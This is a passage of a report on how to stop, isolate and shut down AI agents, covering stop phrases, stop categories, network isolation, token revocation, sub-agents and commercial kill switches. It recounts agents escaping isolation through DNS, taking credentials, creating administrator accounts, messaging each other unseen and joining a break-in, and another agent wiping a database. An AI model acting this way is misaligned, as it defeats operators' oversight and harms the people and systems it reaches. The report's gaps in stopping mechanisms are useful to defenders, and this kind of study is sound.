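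However, a stop phrase works only if it is the whole message. "Please stop" is on the list, but OpenClaw treats "please stop deleting my mail" as an ordinary message. By default, it now adds such messages to the active run only after the current tool calls finish. If one call contains a loop that deletes hundreds of emails, the agent could receive the order to stop after it has deleted them all. The documentation describes the current software, so it is unclear whether this happened to Yue.

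Replit, which makes an agent for writing software, also lets users queue messages until the active turn ends, and provides a separate Stop control. Separating the stop control from ordinary messages matters more than the exact wording of a stop phrase. OpenClaw's stop phrases work because ordinary software, rather than the model, recognises them and aborts the run. But OpenClaw's FAQ tells users to end background programs that the agent has started by asking the agent to run a command, which works only if the agent complies.

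The public evidence for this case comes almost entirely from Yue's posts and screenshots. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) has a cautious "reportedly" in its title. The mechanism is still plausible, and OpenClaw's developers changed the stop phrases straight away. Unlike the office in the robot example, Yue could see each command as the agent ran it, knew which computer it was on, and was close enough to run to that computer. The case illustrates how an operator can lose the means of stopping an agent while still seeing what it is doing.

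### The Fire Scout flight

On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators were testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, at the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, they lost contact with the aircraft and could no longer monitor or control it. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that the Fire Scout's program should have brought it back to base, but it flew northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington.

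CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the operators had no communication with the aircraft for about 20 minutes, and that the aircraft was about 40 miles from the capital. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station.

The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), citing Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, making it abandon the routine and continue on its course. An office agent could have the same fault. If its harness is supposed to shut down after ten minutes without a microphone signal, an email that arrives in the ninth minute might reset the clock.

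The Fire Scout lost its communications and kept its sensors, which is roughly the reverse of a partial shutdown. It still illustrates the operator's side of the problem, because for 20 minutes the operators could not see what the aircraft was doing or correct it, and the automatic routine meant to cover this gap had failed. The helicopter's transponder, a device that identifies an aircraft to air-traffic controllers, signalled that it had lost communications, and the Navy stayed in touch with the aviation authority. The second ground station then gave the operators another way to reach the aircraft. A silent office robot has no equivalent of that transponder unless someone sets one up, such as a status light that the hosting provider's records control.

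Failures like this were rare even then. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, and The Register describes lost links as routine events that seldom have serious consequences. It also reports a worse case, in which a manned fighter had to shoot down an MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan because the drone's operators could not regain control before it reached the border.

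### What the cut does achieve

One benefit of cutting an agent's sensors and voice is speed. Anyone standing next to the robot can pull out a cable in seconds if they can reach and recognise it, while finding the person with the password for the hosting account may take hours.

The cut also ends recording in the room, which may be all that the employee who complained about the camera wanted. The technician has to disconnect every sensor on the machine to achieve this, including the laser scanner and any second microphone. Unplugging the sensors is better than muting them, because an intruder, or an agent with access to the settings, could unmute them. Employees can also see that a cable is unplugged, without having to trust a setting. The agent must have no access to other cameras or microphones in the room, and someone still has to deal with the recordings it has already saved.

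Without a speaker, the agent can no longer use its voice to persuade, distress or instruct people in the room. If it also has no screen to write on and can't use another speaker nearby, a visitor who has no other contact with it is almost completely protected, but an employee who receives its emails is much less so.

Whether the cut prevents physical action depends on the machine. A robot will stop if its wheel controller treats a missing sensor reading as an error and brakes, but it may keep driving if the controller treats the gap as "no change". Switching off the motors, as the technician did, reliably stops a wheeled robot on a level floor. A robot on a ramp also needs a brake that holds without power, and an arm carrying something heavy needs a support, or it may drop its load. Even with the motors off, the agent can still act physically if it can operate another machine over the network,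 such as a second robot or an automatic door.

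## Choosing what to cut first: voice, network, processing or power

The technician in the office-robot example started with the camera, microphone and speaker because they were within reach. Someone with the password to the hosting account could instead have blocked the server's network traffic, removed some of the agent's tools, suspended the program or turned the server off. These options differ in what they leave running and how much an investigator can learn afterwards.

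### Five cuts compared

Isolation means blocking an agent's network traffic, though its process may still run. When a process is suspended, the operating system stops giving it processor time but keeps its memory, so it can later continue from the same point. The table shows what each cut alone would do to the office robot.

| Cut | What stops | What continues | Evidence that survives | What can break |
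| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors and voice | Recording and speech in the room | Mail, orders, cloud programs, sub-agents | Everything, but the agent can still alter files | Tasks that use the robot's readings |
| Network isolation of the server | New mail, orders and cloud commands from that server | The model and harness; programs elsewhere; accepted orders | Memory, disk and other companies' logs | Half-finished transfers, monitoring, remote stop commands |
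| Selected tools | Actions through those tools | Everything else, including other routes to the same result | Everything, but the agent can still alter files | Tasks that need the tools |
| Suspending the process | New turns | Programs elsewhere; possibly the wheels | Memory, disk and other companies' logs | Locked records, expired logins, old data on resuming |
| Power to the server | Everything on that server | Programs elsewhere; the robot's own battery | Disk and other companies' logs, but not memory | Half-written files; the server may restart by itself |

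None of the five reaches a sub-agent that runs on another machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, said isolating a single computer may not be enough when an agent can use many tools and connected services. The operator therefore has to repeat the cut at each place in the inventory and revoke the agent's credentials.

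The effect of removing a tool depends on where the block is. If the harness only stops offering the tool for ordering supplies, the agent may still be able to start a program in its cloud account that logs in to the supplier's website. A block at the supplier, or at a gateway that all of the agent's traffic must pass through, would also stop this. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October 2026 three US agencies recommended a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist (a list of the only destinations an agent may reach). With an allowlist, the office robot could keep its mail provider and lose the rest of the internet, though an agent can do a lot of harm by mail alone.

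An operator can also cut the link between the harness and the model. OpenAI announced a system that does this, Control Room, on 9 November 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, each job on the company's research infrastructure gets an identifier, which it attaches to every request for model output. The engine that runs the model checks with Control Room before it answers, and refuses if someone has stopped the job. A stop order takes up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the system briefly stores earlier permissions to cope with the traffic.

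OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the job code themselves, and that code changes often and may be faulty. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), the job code keeps running after the stop. A script that the model has already launched could therefore presumably keep running too. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI and, according to Diario TI, has not been independently validated.

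### How industrial machines stop

Engineers who build factory machines face a similar choice. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, listed in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*:

- Category 0 removes power immediately, and the machine stops in whatever way it can.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
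- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The controlled part of a stop can be short. In the robot controller described in ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a category 1 stop uses the motors to brake and removes their power after about one second. Without that braking, a heavy machine may coast. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area until it has come to rest.

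According to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, an emergency stop must override every other function and be category 0 or 1, with a risk assessment determining which. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 when there is danger. A partial shutdown is weaker than all three categories, because even a category 2 stop ends the machine's movement, while the office robot's agent can keep acting through its accounts.

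The standard is about power to the actuators, the motors and other parts that move, so the machine's control computer can stay on. A software agent acts on the world mainly through its network connection, so the nearest equivalent of a category 0 stop is to cut that connection at once and leave the computer running. The equivalent of category 1 is to let the current action finish and then cut the connection. Suspending the process while its access rights still work is closest to category 2. It suits a pause, but an operator shouldn't treat it as the end of an emergency.

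People repairing a stopped machine need to know that it will stay stopped. Under a procedure called lockout, they put a lock on the switch or valve that supplies its energy. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, made this a national rule in *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). The rule's current text, in eCFR's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, covers injuries from unexpected start-up and the release of stored energy.

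Locking the switch is not enough, because a machine with no supply may still hold stored energy in a charged capacitor or a compressed spring. Keene State College's policy requires staff to release that energy, prevent it from building up again, and use test equipment to verify that the machine is isolated. Verification typically also includes trying the normal controls to confirm that nothing happens, according to Ulonia, an unsigned summary of the rule. When several people work on one machine, OSHA says the authorised employees must have the opportunity to verify the isolation themselves.

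An agent's equivalent of stored energy is pending work, such as a scheduled job or a supply order. If the technician isolates the server for a day while 40 messages arrive in the agent's mailbox, reconnecting the server could start 40 turns within minutes. For machines, Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* requires that resetting a stop not create a hazardous situation. Under the same rule, the technician would deal with the mailbox before reconnecting the server.

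The analogy fails in a few places. A worker can find and lock the cables and pipes that carry energy to a machine, but anyone who can read an agent's credentials can copy them, and the agent's program can start again on another computer without touching the original. A padlock stops everyone without the key, while anyone with administrator rights can bypass a software lock, and that may include the agent. Verification is also harder because an agent has several triggers, so a single test like pressing a machine's only start button doesn't show that the agent will stay off.

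### Why incident responders isolate first

People who respond to cyberattacks have often had to choose between disconnecting a machine from the network and cutting its power. *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's checklist for attacks that encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, puts disconnecting first. Responders should identify the affected systems and isolate them immediately. If the attack has reached several systems, they should take the whole network offline at the switch. If they can't do that quickly, they should unplug the affected machines from the network or take them off the Wi-Fi.

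CISA recommends powering a machine down only if there is no way to disconnect it from the network. Powering down erases the machine's volatile memory and any evidence in it. For an agent, this evidence could include the record of the current task and an action that the model has chosen but the harness has not yet carried out.

For cloud systems, CISA recommends a snapshot, which is a copy of the disk at one moment. It misses anything the harness kept only in memory. Hosting providers usually rent out virtual machines (simulated computers that share a physical one), and many can suspend a virtual machine and save its memory to disk. For the office robot, that would preserve more than a disk snapshot alone.

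Cutting the network connection also closes the channel that a partial shutdown leaves open. OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company resumed training its most capable models on 1 October 2026 with the models disconnected from the internet. Those models keep their processing but lose their network access, whereas the office robot kept its network access after the technician's partial shutdown.

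OpenAI had paused that training because an earlier attempt at isolation was incomplete. Diario TI reports that in September an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. An operator who blocks web traffic but still allows name lookups has therefore not fully isolated an agent. Blocking everything and then reopening what the operators need is safer.

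CISA also tells responders to coordinate by phone or another separate channel, because intruders may be reading the organisation's messages and could react by spreading further. The same advice applies to the office robot, because an email about shutting it down at noon could appear in the agent's input on its next turn. The agent might not act on the email, but a phone call avoids the risk.

Isolation is the wrong first step when the damage is happening on the machine itself. The consultancy Sikich advises powering down a computer as quickly as possible if it may still be encrypting files, and otherwise leaving it on and disconnecting it. An agent deleting files on its own server presents the same problem. Suspending the whole server would also stop the deletion and would preserve the memory, so cutting the power is better only if suspending takes too long or fails.

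Official guidance for AI agents is only a few months old. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the response steps as preserving evidence, automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents, and revoking the credentials they accessed. These steps go further than the first steps of the ransomware checklist, probably because the agencies define these incidents as ones in which the AI system is the source of the harm. A company wants to recover a computer infected with ransomware, but it has less reason to keep a misbehaving agent running once it has copied the agent's memory.

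### The case for keeping a connection

The best argument against isolation is that it can prevent the operator from monitoring or stopping the agent. Many servers send logs and receive the stop command over the same connection that the agent uses. If the technician blocks all traffic to the rented server, the model and the harness can keep working on files stored there, and nobody outside can see or stop that work.

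The problem is worse for a robot with its own computer. *Disconnected but resilient* (Meyer and Larmanjat, 2026) advises developers at Google Cloud's customers to let drones, vehicles and robots switch to a smaller model on the device when they lose the internet. This is sensible for a drone inspecting a pipeline, but if someone cuts the connection to stop such a machine, it may keep moving under a less capable model, with no one watching. Meyer and Larmanjat partly recognise the risk, since they want operators to be able to halt rogue agents even in disconnected environments.

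A management path is a separate connection, which the agent cannot use, that lets operators block all of the agent's traffic and still observe or stop the system. Many servers contain a small second computer with its own network port that can turn off the main computer even if the main computer's software has crashed. For a rented server, the management path is usually the hosting provider's control panel. For a robot, it could be a radio-controlled switch between the battery and the motors.

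A management path may need extra hardware and a second network line, and someone who knows how to use it has to be available at night. It also creates powerful accounts that the company must protect. For one office robot, most of this already exists, and the main task is to keep the control panel's password away from the agent. A company with robots in 40 buildings would need a second connection to each building.

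A management path can fail because it isn't separate. If the hosting provider sends password-reset links to a mailbox that the agent reads, the agent could take over the control panel. The path may also depend on the system it is supposed to control. After an outage at OpenAI, BestHub listed several remedies, including emergency access to the control plane (the software that manages the servers) so that engineers could reach it even under heavy load.

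Control systems also cause failures. On 9 July 2025, a faulty change to one of OpenAI's control-plane clusters caused more requests to a production model to fail for about 20 minutes and greatly increased errors in ChatGPT search for about 35 minutes. The cluster mainly managed low-priority work, but it was also managing part of the live service.

The operator also has to decide what the agent does when the management path goes down. TechTarget suggests switching the agent to a locked or limited mode, so that a network fault cannot leave a malfunctioning agent running with no way to stop it. Similarly, in Control Room, the engines refuse all requests while the service is down. The drawback is that every fault in the stopping mechanism also interrupts the agent's work. That matters little for an agent that orders paper, but a hospital that relied on an agent to pass on urgent messages would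 need a person or a second path ready to take over.

### Unfinished work

A cut at the wrong moment can leave a task half done, and the damage depends on the kind of task. Changes within one database are usually the easiest to interrupt safely. Programmers group related changes into a transaction, which the database applies either completely or not at all. If the agent's connection drops halfway through, the database undoes the part it has received. Suspending the agent can be worse than disconnecting it, because the transaction may stay open and lock the affected records so nobody else can edit them.

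This protection doesn't cover work that involves two systems. Suppose the agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new system and deletes each old record after copying it. If the operator stops it after 6,000, the records are split between two databases, and neither will undo the move by itself. TechTarget recommends rollback mechanisms that return files and databases to an earlier safe state, but these only work if someone set them up before the agent started.

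The worst moment to cut the network during a payment is after the agent has sent the request but before the bank's reply arrives. The bank has paid, but the agent's record still shows the invoice as open, so the agent may pay it again when it restarts. A unique reference on each payment lets the bank refuse the duplicate, if the bank supports this. Otherwise, a person should compare the agent's record with the bank statement before restarting the agent. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at Mitiga, gives similar but more general advice to keep the receiving system's log out of the agent's reach and treat the agent's own account as a claim that still needs evidence.

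The operator should stop a moving robot before isolating anything. Blocking the server's traffic also cuts off the harness's commands to the wheels, and if the wheel controller keeps following the last command it received, the robot will keep moving. The operator should therefore brake, switch off the motors, and then block the network.

Operators can adapt a category 1 stop to software by blocking new actions, giving the current one a fixed time to finish, and then isolating the agent. This works well if they know what the current action is and have no reason to distrust it. If the current action caused the alarm, they should cut it off and repair the result later. Someone may need a few days to finish an interrupted migration by hand, but nobody can recover customer records once the agent has sent them to a stranger.

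### Steering an agent instead of stopping it

Many problems with agents don't justify the disruption of a partial shutdown. Check Point, a security company that prefers to steer agents, thinks the most common problem is an agent that pursues its task too single-mindedly. ETN gives the example of an agent that meets an obstacle and uses a tool it shouldn't, deletes files, or fetches data from places it has no permission to use. In Check Point's own experiments, offering such agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking the dangerous action, and the agents completed their tasks nearly as often as they did with no security mechanism. Check Point wants to sell this approach and tested it only in research trials, so the size of the benefit in an ordinary office is uncertain.

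There are simpler ways to restrict an agent. TechRadar's earlier opinion piece argues for revoking access to one specific system and leaving the rest of the agent's access in place. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that tracks an entire long session and can pause it, after which the user reviews what happened and may let the agent continue. With this kind of pause, a false alarm may delay the user by two minutes instead of losing them an afternoon's work.

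Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* similarly describes the emergency stop on physical machines as a backup, not a primary way of reducing risk. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns of the opposite mistake, in which organisations suspend entire systems unnecessarily because they can't tell how far an AI incident extends.

Steering is too slow if the agent can do irreversible damage before anyone reviews its actions. Vallas, in *Containing AI agents of chaos*, describes an agent at a company called PocketOS that tried to fix what looked like a configuration problem. It found a credential with excessive rights in an unrelated file and wiped the customer database and its backups in nine seconds. Vallas works for a firm that sells physical disconnection, but the speed of the deletion is still a fair warning. A person reading an alert would almost certainly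 have been too late to help, though software that blocked the deletion beforehand could have.

A rough calculation shows how long an operator can afford to wait:

worst loss while waiting = waiting time × actions per second × largest loss per action

If the supplies sub-agent can place one order every ten seconds, each costing up to €200, taking five minutes to think carefully could cost 300 × 0.1 × €200 = €6,000. The company might accept that to avoid a needless stop. The calculation doesn't help with an agent that can delete the only copy of a database with one command, because even one such action is unacceptable.

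Even Check Point calls for an immediate, automatic stop when an outside attacker has taken control of an agent. The same applies if the monitor has failed or the agent has tampered with it, since steering depends on seeing what the agent is about to do. Another restriction is also a poor choice for an agent that has already found a way around one.

People can be slow to stop a run even when the monitor works. During the DNS incident in September, OpenAI's monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing it three minutes later. The run didn't stop automatically as expected, staff were unsure whether it should have, and they ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI.

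### Which cut to make first

The people on duty will decide faster if someone has settled the main choices in advance. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without breaking its live service, and what doing nothing would cost. For the office robot, it could look like this:

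| Situation | First cut | Next step | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone objects to being recorded or spoken to, and the agent otherwise behaves normally | Sensors and voice | Block its access to other cameras and saved recordings | Staff assume that the agent is off |
| The robot may injure someone | Motors, with braking if there is time | Isolate the server | The robot coasts or drops its load |
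| The agent oversteps in one task, and people can reverse the result | The tool involved, at the gateway or the receiving service | Watch for other routes to the same result | The agent does something irreversible |
| Mail, orders or cloud activity that nobody can explain | Network | Suspend the server and save its memory | Sub-agents keep working elsewhere |
| The agent is destroying files on its own server | Suspend the whole server, or cut power if that fails | Isolate it before anyone resumes it | Cutting power erases the memory |
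| The monitor has failed, or the agent has tampered with it | Network | Suspend the server through the management path | A false alarm interrupts useful work |

If the cause is unclear and the agent can act on anything important, a reasonable default order is:

1. Bring any moving parts to a halt and switch off the motors.
2. Isolate the server and every other machine where the agent or a sub-agent runs, leaving only the management path open. A second person should start revoking credentials at the same time.
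3. Suspend the agent and its sub-agents, and save the memory and disks.
4. Check the records of the bank, the suppliers and the mail provider, and then cancel or complete the unfinished work by hand.
5. Disconnect the sensors and the speaker. Someone standing next to the robot can do this earlier once it has stopped moving, as long as it doesn't delay the other steps.
6. Turn off the power after someone has confirmed that the saved copies are readable.

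If the hosting provider's panel can suspend a whole server with one click, it makes sense to do that before isolating the server from the network, because a suspended server can't send anything. The operator should still block its network access before resuming it, because the agent will continue from where it stopped.

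## Revoking access, stopping copies and preventing restarts

Suspending the server temporarily stops the office robot's main agent, but the agent still has its mail and cloud accounts, and its three sub-agents may be running on other machines. A full shutdown also requires revoking access to those accounts, stopping the sub-agents and preventing restarts. Much of this work is done away from the robot, such as changing the settings of a mail account or phoning a supplier.

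### The procedure in order

These steps begin after someone has stopped any moving parts and listed the agent's accounts and programs. They follow the order given earlier, isolating the agent before suspending it, and add the measures needed to keep it off.

1. Block new tasks. The technician holds incoming mail at the mail provider and closes any other queue from which the harness takes work. Otherwise, a message that arrives halfway through the shutdown can start another turn, and perhaps a fourth sub-agent that is on nobody's list.
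2. Deny outbound traffic from every machine where the agent or a sub-agent runs, leaving only the management path. Revoking a dozen credentials may take an hour. With a working connection, the agent could use that hour to complete a payment or start another copy in its cloud account.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials, including those for any accounts it created. A firewall around the rented server has no effect on a program that the agent started in the cloud, and that program can keep ordering supplies until the supplier rejects its login.
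4. Stop the main process and the sub-agents, after saving their memory if there is time. A process without network access or credentials can still delete files on its own server, and it may resume its work if someone reconnects it.
5. Cancel timers and queued jobs. The operating system or a cloud service usually stores these separately from the agent, so a job set for seven tomorrow morning can run even though the agent's process ended tonight.
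6. Disable automatic restarts. Hosting software often starts a replacement within seconds when a program ends, because it treats a deliberate stop like a crash. A similar setting may bring the agent back when someone reboots the server months later.
7. Contact outside services that hold accounts or running work. The supplier may be able to cancel an order it has already accepted, and the hosting provider can look for servers missing from the company's list. If nobody calls, the order arrives and the company has to pay for it.

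Blocking tasks and traffic comes first because each usually takes only a few changes, and it limits the damage while staff work through the slower steps. If there are enough staff, they can do several steps at once.

The order of the steps should change in some cases. If the hosting software replaces a stopped program within seconds, the technician should disable restarts before stopping the process. Many hosting systems have a setting for how many copies of a program should run, and changing it to zero both stops the program and prevents restarts. The phone call may also need to come earlier. If it is half past eleven and a €5,000 order ships at noon, someone should ring the supplier while the technician is still holding the mail.

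The technician should revoke the agent's login to the cloud account but keep the company's own. If the company locks itself out, the programs in that account may keep running while nobody can log in to stop them. If a purchasing clerk shares a login with the supplies sub-agent, revoking it also stops the clerk's work, so staff may hesitate to revoke it. Giving each agent a separate login avoids this.

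### Sub-agents and copies

A main agent may treat a missing sub-agent as a fault and replace it. Suppose the main agent checks once a minute, and the technician needs two minutes to find and stop each of the three sub-agents. After six minutes the technician has stopped all three, but their replacements are running or about to start. Stopping the main agent first prevents this. But sub-agents often keep running after the program that started them stops, especially on other machines, so the technician still has to stop each one.

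Finding sub-agents can take longer than stopping them. A cloud provider's list shows which programs are running, but it may not show which agent started them. If the company gives every sub-agent its own credential, the list of issued credentials is also a list of sub-agents. CrowdStrike sells a login service that gives each agent its own identity and grants access only for the length of a task, according to SiliconANGLE. A company representative acknowledged that the system isn't foolproof. For example, it can't list an agent that never registered with it.

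If an agent uses another company's model, its harness must call that model for every turn, which normally requires a key from the provider. If the operator revokes that key, no copy that relies on it can take new turns, including copies nobody has found. Revoking the key won't stop a script that the agent has already launched, or a copy that has a different key or runs its own model. For an ordinary office agent, it is still probably the most useful single credential to revoke.

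### Tokens that outlive the account

Disabling an agent's account may not end its access straight away. A service often gives the agent a token, a credential that normally works for a limited time, which the agent sends with each request instead of logging in again.

Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, states in its documentation that to stop an agent from obtaining new tokens, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the linked application, and the authorisation server that issues the tokens. Tokens that the agent already holds stay valid until they expire, unless an administrator explicitly revokes them.

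A token can keep working after someone disables the agent's account, usually because of how the receiving service checks it. Many services check only the issuer's digital signature and the expiry time, both of which are in the token itself. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the service doesn't find out that the account has been disabled. Explicitly revoking a token takes effect immediately only at services that ask the issuer about each token or keep an up-to-date list of revoked ones. An administrator therefore needs to know in advance how each important service checks tokens.

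A short calculation gives a sense of the numbers:

further calls = agents × calls per minute × average minutes left on their tokens

Take a company with 50 agents that each make 6 calls a minute, using tokens that last 60 minutes. If every agent received a new token just before the administrator disabled the accounts, they can still make 50 × 6 × 60 = 18,000 calls. If the expiry times are evenly spread over the hour, the average token has 30 minutes left, and the total falls to about 9,000. Shorter tokens reduce both figures in proportion:

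| Token lifetime | Further calls if all tokens are new | Further calls if expiry times are evenly spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes | 18,000 | about 9,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1,500 | about 750 |

The two lifetimes are assumptions and don't come from Okta. The calculation also assumes that each agent has one token and can't renew it, that the agents keep calling at the same rate, and that the services accept a token until it expires. Finally, it assumes that nobody revokes the tokens, blocks the traffic or stops the agents. If the expiry times fall at random within the hour, the total for 60-minute tokens will usually be between about 7,500 and 10,500.

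If the tokens' expiry times are evenly spread, the agents make about 3,900 of the 9,000 calls in the first 15 minutes, when most of the tokens still work. An administrator who revokes all the tokens after 15 minutes therefore prevents only a little over half of the calls. Denying outbound traffic in the first minute would prevent nearly all of them, at least from machines that the company controls.

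With short-lived tokens, the 50 agents would renew their tokens 600 times an hour instead of 50, and all of them would lose access within five minutes if the authorisation server failed.

As with bandwidth, the number of calls is a poor measure of the harm. The calculation also doesn't cover all access. Many keys have no expiry date, and some services check a token only when a connection opens, then leave the connection open for hours. The technician has to revoke those keys and close those connections separately.

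### How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a well-documented case of an incomplete shutdown. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and intended to keep the agents off the internet. In late May, an internal team had already seen agents leaving messages for each other and going online without permission.

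The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | Traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop | The evaluation continued |
| 5–6 July | Took a compromised internal server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server | The models and the evaluation |
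| 7 July | Resumed its cybersecurity evaluations | Agents had regained internet access by 8 July |
| 19 July | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs after another alert | Accounts and programs that agents had created |
| 20 July | Blocked new ExploitGym runs, cut outbound traffic, removed agents' accounts and programs, and contacted Hugging Face | Other workloads using the same family of models |
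| 23 July | Staff reported that all workloads of the model family had shut down, and locked the model files | At least one saved version of a model |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference for the main model involved and for models derived from it | The same saved version |
| 29 July | Found the remaining version, which had little traffic, and shut it down | None that OpenAI reported |

The decision on 27 June not to pause the test is easier to understand in context. The test asked agents to attack software, so an alert about suspicious network activity could have looked like expected behavior. The responders had also found the source of the alert, which usually counts as progress. But pausing would only have delayed an evaluation, and the break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the alert as one of several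 missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

In early July, OpenAI went much further and revoked credentials, but it was mainly dealing with a damaged server. Heavy agent activity had caused an outage late on 4 July, and responders discovered the compromise while investigating it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the server erased the agents' message board as a side effect, and that the leaders handling the response did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI then let the same kind of work resume, and the agents were back online within about a day. An operator who has revoked an agent's access should keep new tasks blocked until someone can explain what the agent was doing with that access.

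The response on 19 July was faster, but still slow compared with the agents. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and terminated six programs that models had started. A list of the access OpenAI had deliberately given its agents would not have included any of these, so the operator also has to search for accounts created since the agent started.

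Shutting down only the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would have left other agents running. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model, in a separate evaluation run, regained administrator access to the rebuilt server.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. This contact let the two companies work out that they were probably looking at the same incident. Until then, OpenAI had been treating the alert as an internal problem.

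The report on 23 July that all workloads had shut down was still wrong on 29 July, when OpenAI found a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved during training. It is unclear how much the stop on 25 July added to the one two days earlier, but the fact that there were two suggests that "all workloads" was hard to define, even inside the company. Staff probably missed the checkpoint because it had little traffic. A search for busy programs tends to overlook quiet ones, so it should also cover every place where someone could have stored or started a copy. OpenAI later moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, which makes an unauthorised restart much harder.

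Most of this account comes from OpenAI, although CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research separately reviewed the models' behaviour. The case is also extreme, because OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent, and the model was running on a large research system with many separate evaluations. An office with one agent and three sub-agents has far fewer places to search, but probably has nobody on call to search them. OpenAI has since changed its procedures, including a rule that staff should pause an activity they can't clear within 30 minutes.

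### What commercial kill switches stop

Several companies now sell kill switches for agents, but the products do different things. CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. About two months earlier, a CrowdStrike representative had told SiliconANGLE that the company didn't have a kill switch in the form customers might expect.

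The first version of CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch seems to do less than the launch announcement described. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that it stops the agent first at a gateway, with control on the endpoint (the computer where the agent runs) to follow "soon". DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* also lists endpoint termination as planned. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the feature can block an agent's access to its model through the gateway, but that controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers are still in development. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the switch as quick control over "AI model access" and a foundation for wider containment.

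Blocking the model is still worthwhile, for the same reason as revoking the model key. If the agent's requests pass through the gateway, it can't take another turn. An agent that reaches its model by another route, or runs a small model on its own computer, presumably continues until another control stops it.

The table compares four products. The second column gives the vendors' claims or news reports of them, while the last column is an inference from how the products work:

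| Product | What it is supposed to stop | What triggers it | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Model access through a gateway, relaunch on chosen machines, access to the company network | An authorised administrator | Scripts already running on the computer; work in outside accounts |
| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | Traffic for one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account | An operator | Local scripts, timers, accepted orders |
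| Okta for AI Agents | New tokens | An administrator who disables three components | Existing tokens; the agent's process |
| ServiceNow kill switch | A trigger that keeps starting an agent on the same records | A daily automatic check, which only sends warnings by default | Runs already under way; any fault other than repetition |

MuleSoft makes the broadest claims about stopping agents at different scales. Its switch acts at every model proxy, the software that passes an agent's requests to a model. This should help when an agent has several routes to a model, provided they all use MuleSoft's proxies. The company says neighbouring agents will also refuse the stopped agent's requests.

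MuleSoft also says a single "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact state before the stop. The company argues that operators will act on a suspicion sooner if a false alarm loses them only a few seconds. That seems right, and the problem is real, since OpenAI's staff let a run continue in June. But an exact restoration also brings back the agent's old information, so an operator should check the unfinished work first, which may take much longer than a few seconds.

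As of June 2026, Okta's switch was entirely manual, so neither a policy violation nor unusual behaviour triggered it. Until it releases automatic triggers, Okta tells customers who need a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff. Those instructions should name all three components and include revoking the existing tokens, because someone who disables the agent's record but forgets the authorisation server has completed only part of the procedure.

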